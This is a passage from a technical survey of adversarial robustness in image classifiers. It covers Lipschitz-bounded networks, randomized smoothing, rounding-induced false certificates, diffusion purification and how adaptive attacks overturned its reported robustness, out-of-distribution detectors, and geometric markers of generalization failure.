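The matrix exp(A) is always orthogonal, so the new weights are too. Computing it exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, so Hu and colleagues use only the first few terms of its power series. For the smallest steps they stop after A²/2. A direct calculation shows that each of these steps stretches vectors by at most about two parts in ten million. To keep the errors from accumulating, they reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. Every few steps, they also go back and apply only half of the accumulated update,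 which steadies the training. Leaving out either the resets or the half-updates lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just under a percentage point.

### Shifts instead of convolutions

A network for images also has to combine neighbouring positions. A convolution does this with weighted sums, but very few convolutions preserve distances. For example, a filter with two neighbouring entries, a and b, turns an image with a single pixel of value 1 into a and b, so preserving length requires a² + b² = 1. It turns two adjacent pixels of value 1 into a, a + b and b, whose squared length is 2 + 2ab. The original squared length was 2, so a or b must be zero.

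Hu and colleagues state as a general theorem that a single-channel filter with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if exactly one entry is nonzero and that entry is 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their proof has a gap, and the theorem fails for filters as wide as the image. On a row of three pixels, the filter with entries 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 preserves every distance. The theorem does hold for filters up to about half the image's width, which covers ordinary convolutions. The certificates are unaffected because they rely only on the fact that shifts preserve distances.

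LipNeXt therefore uses shifts. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, moves a sixteenth of them one position in each of four directions, and reverses the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2 to 53.6 per cent. Shifting every channel gave 67.4 per cent, and Hu and colleagues suspect that this is because the network loses information about position.

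The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier designs on CIFAR-10. BRONet builds orthogonal convolutions with Fourier transforms, and AOL rescales its weights so that they become nearly orthogonal.

| Network | Weights | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
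| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic images, the larger LipNeXt was better at the smallest radius and worse at the other two. Hu and colleagues found that as networks grew still larger, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, which they attributed to overfitting on a small dataset. Synthetic images raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 6 points for the 256-million-weight LipNeXt and by almost 8 for BRONet. With these images, LipNeXt led BRONet by less than a point despite having nearly four times as many weights.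 On CIFAR-10, extra data therefore helped more than the new design.

### Does certified accuracy grow with size?

Earlier certified networks improved little with size. In one family, SLL, increasing the number of weights from 41 to 236 million raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 34.7 to 36.7 per cent. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) reports that a different design with 39 million weights reached 24.7 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ahead of an SLL network with 1.1 billion. Hu (2023) observed in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the best networks at the time tended to underfit their training data, because adding capacity is hard when no layer may increase the distance between inputs. Adding large orthogonal layers at the end of the network and training on generated images as well raised certified accuracy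 by up to 8.5 points.

LipNeXt improved more steadily. Hu and colleagues tested it on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius. Widening the layers raised certified accuracy from 22.9 per cent at about 64 million weights to 30.0 per cent at a billion, and each doubling of the number of weights added between 1.6 and 2.0 points. Adding layers helped only up to a point, with accuracy at 26.9 per cent for 64 layers and 26.8 per cent for 128. Five widths are too few to tell whether accuracy would level off in larger networks, as it does in the curve Bartoldson and colleagues fitted for adversarial training.

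On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, doubling the number of weights from one to two billion raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 21.1 to 22.4 per cent. If each further doubling added the same 1.3 points, reaching 40 per cent would take more than 10,000 times as many weights. This is a crude extrapolation from a single doubling, but it suggests that width alone will not be enough.

The comparison with earlier work on ImageNet also favours LipNeXt, because its lead of 8 points at radius 1 is over a network with 51 million weights, about a fortieth of its size. At radius 36/255, a BRONet with 86 million weights, trained with synthetic images, had a certified accuracy of 40.7 per cent. LipNeXt, trained without them, had 40.3 per cent with one billion weights and 41.2 per cent with two billion. Training the large LipNeXt on synthetic ImageNet images would show whether the gains from size and synthetic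 data can be combined.

*A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020) conjectured that a smooth fit needs a large enough network, but capacity doesn't seem to limit results on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained networks with L = 1 until they fitted the training images robustly. One had nearly perfect certified accuracy on those images even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Doubling the amount of training data added about 5 points of certified test accuracy, while extra compute helped much less and its benefit levelled off.

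They also constructed a problem that is easy to learn but very hard to learn robustly. Each input has many coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. One more coordinate is tiny, and its sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can use that sign to be right every time, but an attacker can set the tiny coordinate to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, which requires seeing most of the possible combinations of the large coordinates. With 22 large coordinates there are about 4.2 million combinations, so a robust classifier trained on 50,000 examples can do barely better than guessing on average.

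CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2 per cent of the variance, and an ordinary network still classified about 85 per cent of test images correctly. But the signal in the remaining directions is so small that an attack can erase it. The 16 directions with the most variance contain 72 per cent of it, yet an ordinary network using just those classified only about 43 per cent correctly. Robust networks therefore have to rely on patterns that are harder to learn from few examples, which could explain why synthetic images help them so much.

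### Randomized smoothing

The main alternative to a Lipschitz network works with almost any classifier, including a transformer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the two most likely classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

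R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The formula has a geometric meaning for two classes. Suppose the original classifier has a flat boundary at a distance of 1.16 from the image, and the noise has σ = 0.5. The noise pushes the image across the boundary only when its component in that direction exceeds 1.16, which happens in 1 per cent of cases. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so any other classifier with the same probabilities has at least as large a safe distance after smoothing. The noise is far longer than the change it protects against, with a typical length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image.

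Smoothing also enforces a Lipschitz bound. As Brau and colleagues explain, applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original network. More noise lowers the constant but hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the best noise level for a radius of 0.5 gave 67 per cent clean and 49 per cent certified accuracy, while the best for a radius of 3 gave 44 per cent clean and 12 per cent certified accuracy.

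On ImageNet at a radius of 1, their smoothed network had 37 per cent certified accuracy and 57 per cent clean accuracy. Seven years later, LipNeXt, with two billion weights, had 22.4 per cent certified accuracy and 41.0 per cent clean accuracy, so smoothing is still well ahead in this setting.

Smoothing takes much more computation at test time. Nobody can calculate a large network's class probabilities exactly, so smoothing has to estimate them from samples, which Hu and colleagues say takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. At 10,000 runs each, certifying the 50,000 images usually used to test ImageNet networks takes 500 million runs, compared with 50,000 for a Lipschitz network. Larger certificates need more samples. With σ at 0.5 and an allowed chance of error of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.23 even if every noisy copy gets the same label,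 and 100,000 samples can certify at most 1.91.

The other drawback is that a small share of the certificates may be false, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security is critical. For many other uses, an error rate of one in a thousand would matter much less than the far larger share of images with no certificate.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster, by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the image. Real networks are nonlinear, so a certificate obtained this way is a proof only if it accounts for the approximation error.

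### Certified and attack-tested accuracy

LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 cannot be compared directly with the record of 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack, because the two figures are for different threat models. LipNeXt's figure is for L2 changes of up to 0.141, and the record is for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. Neither set of changes contains the other. An L2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the whole L-infinity box, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy already drops to 55.8 per cent at a radius of 0.42.

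Comparing L2 results with each other is fairer. The 20 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compiled for an L2 limit of 0.5 had a mean accuracy of 76.4 per cent under AutoAttack, about 20 points above LipNeXt's certified accuracy at the slightly easier radius of 0.42. LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7 per cent is about a point higher than the mean of those networks, so clean accuracy does not explain the gap. Some of the gap may be robustness that LipNeXt has but cannot certify, because L = 1 is a worst case over the whole input space. Attacking LipNeXt directly would show how much of the gap this explains.

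### Rounding errors and false certificates

The proofs behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round every number. Brau and colleagues list this among the open problems. Another is that a common way of estimating the spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Methods that approach it from above avoid this error.

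Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much rounding affects certificates, using a certifier that does its own calculations exactly. For three ordinary networks in standard 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search of the certified test images at the usual test radii found none.

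The result was different when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray added a constant of a million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys finer detail before the output layer cancels the constant. The altered CIFAR-10 network lost less than two points of accuracy, and the certifier did not detect the change. At least 370 of its certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false at the usual radius. Someone who downloads a network from an untrusted source therefore can't rely on a certificate that ignores rounding.

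Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so raising L does not solve the problem. Murray's certifier instead calculates the largest possible rounding error near the image and requires the margin to exceed that as well. It takes milliseconds per image and loses few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the lost ones.

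Rounding matters more at low precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates for ordinary networks at radii of up to 0.009. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which rounds eight times more coarsely than the format Murray tested. Using bfloat16 keeps training fast at a billion weights, but as Brau and colleagues note, whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process, not just the final certification step.

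## Defences that use the data manifold, and how they fared under attack

A Lipschitz network limits how fast its output changes in every direction, but natural images vary along only a few directions. A defence that uses the data manifold, where natural images lie, might be able to ignore most of what an attacker can do. Some researchers have trained networks to respond mainly to the directions in which real data vary. Other defences move each input back towards the manifold before classifying it, or reject inputs that lie too far away. Many of these defences scored impressively at first, but several lost most of their robust accuracy to attackers who knew exactly how they worked.

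### Training on the directions in which data vary

Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that line up with a few main directions of variation in the data. Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, tested the converse by forcing a network's gradients to align with chosen main directions. The network became more robust to gradient-based attacks.

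A small example shows why this could work. Suppose the centres of two classes are 2 apart along a main axis of variation and 0.2 apart along a minor one. A boundary across the main axis is 1 from each centre, while one across the minor axis is 0.1 from each. If noise is low, both boundaries separate the classes, so little in ordinary training favours the safer one.

Prach and Lampert's experiment with 16 directions suggested that the main directions may not contain enough information for photographs. Geyer and colleagues' method also changes the gradients, so gradient-based attacks are not enough to test it.

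Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, controlled the geometry of a network's internal features instead. They trained three hidden layers of 1,000 units one at a time, freezing each before starting the next. The loss for each layer was

β × CE + |d_F/d_B − α|

CE is the usual classification loss, computed with a fixed random output layer. d_F is the average squared distance between the features of two images of different classes, d_B is the same average for two images of the same class, and α is a target for the ratio d_F/d_B. In one MNIST network, the targets for the three layers were 1.8, 1.05 and 2.62. At a target of 1.05, images of different classes should be barely farther apart than images of the same class, so the loss can keep classes close together as well as separate them.

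On MNIST and a shrunken greyscale version of CIFAR-10, these networks withstood one-step attacks and random noise better than an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Neither one-step attacks nor random noise is a demanding test, because even an ordinary network can withstand many one-step attacks but fail almost completely under PGD.

### Surfaces in three dimensions

Point clouds suit this idea better because the manifold is visible in the data. A point cloud is a set of points sampled from an object's surface, and each point's neighbours show how the surface bends there. In *Beyond Defenses*, Alonso, Li and Li (2026) used this information in MAPR, a training method for clouds of 2,048 points.

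MAPR gives the network 17 extra numbers for each point. One estimates curvature from how far the point lies from the weighted average of its neighbours. The other 16 describe how position and density average out over larger and larger neighbourhoods. MAPR also makes a slightly rotated and jittered copy X′ of each cloud X and adds a penalty to the loss:

D(p, q) / (‖Φ(X) − Φ(X′)‖² + ε)

D measures the difference between p and q, the predicted probabilities for the two versions, Φ stands for the 17 geometric features of each point, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when the prediction changes a lot but the local geometry hardly changes. It works like a limit on a Lipschitz constant, with distance measured by local geometry.

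Alonso and colleagues tested five network designs against eight attacks, including 20-step PGD and attacks that add or remove 100 points. ModelNet40 contains computer-drawn objects, and ScanObjectNN contains scans of real ones. The table shows their results averaged over the five designs.

| Robust accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | MAPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelNet40, mean of eight attacks | 47.0% | 57.5% | 67.1% |
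| ModelNet40, most damaging attack on each design | 5.2% | 14.9% | 41.5% |
| ScanObjectNN, mean of eight attacks | 25.9% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| ScanObjectNN, most damaging attack on each design | 1.4% | 2.9% | 6.4% |

Alonso and colleagues emphasise mean accuracy across attacks, which MAPR raises over ordinary training by 20.02 points on ModelNet40 and 8.83 on ScanObjectNN. But an attacker can choose the most effective attack, which reduces MAPR's accuracy to about 6 per cent on ScanObjectNN's real scans. The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven, because that training used only L2 attacks. Against 20-step L2 attacks on ModelNet40, the two methods tied at about 86 per cent, though MAPR trained roughly twice as fast.

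None of the eight attacks was designed for MAPR. On ModelNet40, an attack built from the gradients of several substitute networks damaged all five MAPR networks more than direct PGD with an L-infinity limit did. An attack that uses the target's own gradients should normally be stronger, so MAPR's gradients may be misleading. The evidence is weak, because the same thing happened with three of the five ordinary networks and the two attacks may have had different budgets. Adding the 17 features without the penalty also left the mean at 47.1 per cent, which suggests that the features alone do not block attacks.

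### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them, makes a defence look more robust than it is. Multiplying a network's scores by a large number is enough to cause it, and leaves every adversarial example in place. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Once the correct class's score is more than about 18 above the other's, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move the input.

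In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three causes of masking and a way round each:

- Some defences include steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
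- Some defences are random, so the gradient differs on each run. The attacker averages it over many runs, which is expectation over transformation (EOT).
- Some defences involve long chains of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the computation in a form that avoids the long chain.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

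Defences that use the manifold are especially prone to masking, because moving an image to the nearest natural one usually takes a search or many runs of a generative model, often with random numbers. One of the six broken defences, PixelDefend, changes pixels to values more probable under a generative model. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, list its accuracy at 95 per cent on clean images and 9 per cent under an attack that combines BPDA and EOT.

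Defense-GAN, which was partly broken, projects each input onto the closest image that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. Even a perfect projection would leave these unchanged, as it would the on-manifold errors found on constructed data.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models offered a better description of natural images. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise, and it can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, runs only the last part of this process:

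1. Shrink the pixel values of the input x slightly and add Gaussian noise z, giving √a · x + √(1 − a) · z.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps. Each step moves the image towards regions where natural images are more probable and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10 with the standard noise schedule, a is about 0.90. This gives the noise a standard deviation of about 41 on the 255-step brightness scale, about five times the attacker's usual limit of eight. Less noise may leave the attack in place, and more noise hides the object along with the attack.

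Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, but this does not mean that the noise erases the attack. The noise is spread over 3,072 directions, while the attack points in just one. If the attacker changes every pixel by the full eight steps, the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images still have centres about ten standard deviations apart along that direction, so a classifier sensitive to it could easily tell them apart.

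DiffPure outperformed adversarial training in its first tests. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it had 70.64 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24 per cent for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. It also worked against attacks it had not been trained to resist. Against L2 perturbations of up to 1, a smaller network with DiffPure had 70.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.2 per cent for one adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks.

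When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, clean accuracy rose slightly but robust accuracy fell to 39.86 per cent, which hinted at a problem with the defence.

### How the figure for DiffPure fell

An attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the whole denoising chain, but storing every step takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead computed the gradient by solving a second equation, using the adjoint method. In practice, the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

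*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced DiffPure's denoising chain with a shorter one that removes the same noise in fewer steps, and computed its gradient directly. With PGD averaged over 20 random runs, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84 per cent, compared with 74.38 per cent when the same attack used the adjoint method. AutoAttack was weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 63.60 per cent.

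Other defences lost more. GDMP, which guides the denoising to keep the result similar to the input, fell from 75.59 to 24.06 per cent. It scored 38.44 per cent without this guidance, so the guidance had made attacks easier. DISCO, a different kind of purifier, fell from 47.18 per cent to zero.

Lee and Kim also found that putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network reduced its robust accuracy, in one case from 69.03 to 58.24 per cent, although Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped. Lee and Kim's own purifier, which adds noise more gradually over eight rounds, reached 55.82 per cent on CIFAR-10, about ten points below adversarial training. On ImageNet it reached 42.15 per cent, three points above adversarial training.

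Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found more errors in how earlier tests computed gradients. Rounding made some tests use slightly different time steps going forwards and backwards. Others averaged too few random runs, or ignored how the input guides the denoising. MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67 per cent. This fell to 25.78 per cent with the missing gradients restored and a majority vote over 128 purifications.

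The way of counting successes matters as much as the gradient. A purifier gives a different result each time, and Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that a single run understates the risk when an attacker can submit an image repeatedly. The results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how much depends on these choices, although the classifiers and test images differ:

| Source | What the test allows | Robust accuracy |
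| --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, one purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD averaged over noise, one purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, majority vote of ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, success if any of ten purifications fails | 17.19% |

The last row applies a strict standard, since an image must survive all ten purifications. If each purification failed independently 16 per cent of the time, an image would meet that standard only about 17 per cent of the time, yet a majority vote would nearly always be right. The standard matters for a spam filter, where a sender can keep trying, and less for a system that sees each image once. But occasional random failures cannot explain the majority-vote result, since most of the attacked images failed in at least half of their purifications.

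Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of how different two images look to people. These cut DiffPure's accuracy to about 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. The changes fall outside the 8/255 limit, so the figures do not belong in the table. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure reached only 0.78 per cent, so the results are not evidence that adversarial training would do better.

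### What a purifier does to an image

Purification can move an attacked image further from the original, although it is usually described as moving the image back. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were about 1.08 from the clean ones in L2 distance before purification and 3.64 afterwards. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers mostly weaken or redirect an attack and rarely reverse it, and that diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially. BPDA usually treats a purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, so its gradients are poor for these defences.

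Most of the movement that Liu and Wei measured came from the purifier's random numbers. They purified slightly altered versions of an image, which formed a cloud with a radius of 1.00. The radius grew to 3.28 when they used different random numbers for each version, but shrank to 0.24 when they used the same ones for all of them.

That shrinking is real protection, and it comes from the geometry of the data. Suppose natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 along the manifold and 0.01 away from it. A gradient step of size h towards higher log-probability multiplies an image's displacement in each direction by 1 − h/variance. With h = 0.005, each step leaves 99.5 per cent of a displacement along the manifold and half of one off it. After ten steps, about 95 per cent of the first remains and 0.1 per cent of the second. A purifier can therefore remove much of an off-manifold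 attack but little of an on-manifold one.

To find out how much this protection was worth, Liu and Wei let the attacker know the random numbers that the purifier would use:

| Attack on a diffusion purifier, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| PGD, random numbers unknown | 71.9% |
| PGD averaged over random runs, random numbers unknown | 59.3% |
| PGD, random numbers known | 23.7% |

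On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.7 to 29.5 per cent when the attacker knew the defence's random numbers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also concluded that most of these defences' apparent robustness comes from randomness. It proposes training the diffusion model on attacked images too.

Averaging over runs only partly solves the attacker's problem. It finds a change to the image that works against the purifier on average, but the purifier uses just one set of random numbers each time it processes an image. The cosine similarity between the averaged attack and the best attack for a particular set was only 0.17.

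How much the purifier shrank small changes to the input predicted the remaining robustness fairly well. With little added noise, it kept 55 per cent of a small change, and robust accuracy was 0.1 per cent. With more noise, it kept 20 per cent, and robust accuracy was 35.3 per cent. Purification in effect multiplies the attacker's budget by the share of the change that survives, and the classifier still has to resist what is left. Better purifiers would need to shrink changes further without losing the object, and a classifier with wider margins would need less shrinking.

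### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers disagree about whether to count robustness that comes from randomness. No real attacker knows the random numbers in advance, so 23.7 per cent is too pessimistic a forecast for a single submission. Randomized smoothing also depends on noise, but it certifies an answer taken over many runs, while DiffPure uses one run and has no such guarantee. Any protection from DiffPure's randomness could also shrink as attackers find better ways to average over it. The test in which the attacker knows the random numbers better measures what the purifier itself contributes.

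Some newer methods replace the single pass of noise and denoising with step-by-step adjustments that make the image more probable under the diffusion model. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) combine a denoised version made with heavy noise, which keeps the overall structure, with one made with light noise, which keeps the details. They report higher robust accuracy than earlier purifiers under several adaptive attacks, including the one from *DiffBreak*, with clearer gains for L-infinity changes than for L2. They also found that attacks can severely overestimate robustness if they don't follow the gradient through the adjustment steps. This problem applies to every method of this type, so the gains need independent testing.

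These defences are still not tested consistently. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD averaged over random runs works better, but it uses a full-gradient version of AutoAttack so that its results can be compared with adversarial training.

Purification defences are hard to evaluate partly because attacking them can take a lot of compute. A limited experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025) used about 2,000 GPU hours on an attack that trained a substitute network to imitate a purifier, and the attack failed. A direct attack that took two GPUs two days put a purifier's worst-case robustness at 14.1 per cent. Anyone who stopped after the failed attack could easily have concluded that purification worked.

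The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that no published adaptive attack has broken the two main diffusion purifiers for text. Given the history with images, this is weak evidence of robustness until someone has seriously tried to break them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A defence can also detect and reject inputs that look unlike the network's training data. Most such detectors measure an input's position in the network's internal feature space, where distances reflect content better than they do in pixel space.

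Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector φ(x) is from the nearest class centre, relative to the normal spread of the features:

M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class centres. M is a squared distance, measured in standard deviations. A displacement of 1 adds 0.25 to M in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, and 100 in a direction where it is 0.1. The formula suits classes that form similar, roughly Gaussian clouds.

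A nearest-neighbour detector scores an input by the distance to its k-th closest training example. This works for clusters of any shape but requires a stored set of examples.

Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the pattern of those distances. If the distances to the k nearest examples are r₁ to r_k, the estimate is

−1 / (average of log(rᵢ/r_k))

Neighbour distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 give an estimated local dimension of about 1.4, while distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give about 9. The estimate is higher when the neighbours are all almost equally far away, as one might expect for an input off the manifold.

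Detectors based on neural collapse use a pattern that appears late in training, in which the features of each class shrink towards their centre and the centres spread out at equal angles. With ten classes, any two centres have a cosine similarity of −1/9 when measured from their common average. The features of an unfamiliar image often don't align well with any centre, so the detector can score the image by how closely its features align with the nearest one.

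Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection mix familiar and unfamiliar images and usually report AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Results depend heavily on which unfamiliar images are chosen, since it is easier to tell house numbers from animals than an unknown breed of dog from known breeds. Even a detector with a good score can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones is correct in only about 2 per cent of its alarms.

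### Detection against an attacker

AUROC averages performance over images that were not chosen to fool the detector, so a high AUROC does not show that the detector can withstand attacks. With 512 features that fit the Gaussian assumption, a real dog picture typically has a Mahalanobis score of about 512. An attacker who can move the features of a cat picture to the centre of the "dog" distribution gets a score of zero, so the picture looks more typical than almost any real dog. Flagging unusually low scores would not help much, because the attacker could aim for 512 instead.

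The same argument applies to the other detectors. Each computes a score from the features, and an attacker who knows the score can include it in the attack's objective. The detector still adds a constraint, which may mean that fewer attacks succeed or that they need larger changes. Measuring how much it helps requires an adaptive attack. It may help very little in an ordinary network, where a small change to the image can move the features a long way.

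Athalye and colleagues completely broke six defences, one of which used local intrinsic dimensionality. Its detector missed adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it. The detector had learned to recognise attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, but attacks can also end elsewhere.

Attackers can also alter unfamiliar inputs. A detector that rejects plain noise might accept it after a slight adjustment. Salvatore and colleagues adjusted noise in this way to get confident answers from ordinary networks.

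### What a credible test requires

An attack on a defence that purifies or rejects inputs has to cover the whole system, including any purifier, detector and random step. Lee and Kim recommend computing the gradient directly through the whole defence, or through a shortened version if memory runs out, and using PGD averaged over random runs. Wesego and Rooshenas add that if the defence adjusts the image in a loop, the gradient has to pass through that loop too. An attack on a detector should count as successful only if the input is both misclassified and accepted.

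Some simple checks can reveal masked gradients. More attack steps should not make the attack much weaker, and an attack computed on a substitute network should not beat one computed directly on the defended network with the same budget. With no limit on how much the image can change, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. Failing any of these checks means the reported robust accuracy is probably too high, though passing them all does not prove that the gradients are sound.

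A test report also has to define failure. For a random defence, it should state the number of runs per image and whether one error or a majority counts as a failure. An image should count as robust only if every attack tried on it fails, since averaging over attacks can hide one that breaks the defence. The same classifier should also be tested without the defence. SODEF, a defence based on a differential equation, looked useful until Lee and Kim attacked it using direct gradients. Its accuracy under that attack was 49.28 per cent, below the 53.69 per cent of the network it was meant to protect.

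Small test sets also limit these evaluations. Attacks on purifiers take so much computation that Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images, so the majority-vote score of 39 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points. That is precise enough to show that DiffPure's original 71 per cent was far too high, but not to rank two purifiers whose scores differ by a few points.

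## Distribution shift: predicting failures and building in symmetry

Distribution shift occurs when a network in use regularly receives out-of-distribution inputs, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a company reuses a network trained on one set of objects to recognise another. Out-of-distribution detectors check inputs one at a time, once the network is in use. Someone choosing between several networks needs to predict earlier, from familiar data alone, which will do badly on data that nobody has collected yet.

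### Markers of failure

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for such a warning in the features a network computes just before its class scores. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease long before anyone knew how the body handles it. A marker, in their sense, is a single number calculated from a network and its familiar data.

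Chou and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of five designs, varying the optimizer, learning rate and weight decay. All the networks correctly classified more than 99 per cent of the training images and between 88 and 95 per cent of the test images. The researchers then tested them on classes that are not in CIFAR-10, taken from CIFAR-100 and a shrunken version of ImageNet. A ten-class network cannot name new classes, so they froze each network and trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its features. A network "fails" here if its features are of little use for the new classes. This is milder than a classifier going wrong without warning, because the probe gets labelled examples of the new classes.

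Networks with nearly the same test accuracy differed widely in probe accuracy. Test accuracy predicted probe accuracy only weakly and inconsistently, while measures of the shape of each class's features predicted it much better.

### Capacity, radius and alignment

The features of all the images in one class form a cloud of points. Manifold capacity measures how easily flat boundaries can separate the clouds of different classes:

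1. Project all the clouds onto a random subspace with n dimensions.
2. Split the classes at random into two groups, and check whether a flat boundary separates the groups.
3. Find the smallest n at which this succeeds at least half the time.

The capacity is the number of classes divided by that n. Clouds that stay separable in few dimensions have a high capacity. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, use an approximate formula for it:

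capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

The radius R is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and the dimension D is the number of directions in which the cloud varies. Both measures give most weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. With D = 10 and R = 1, the capacity is 0.2, so 100 classes need about 500 dimensions. Doubling R to 2 raises this to about 800.

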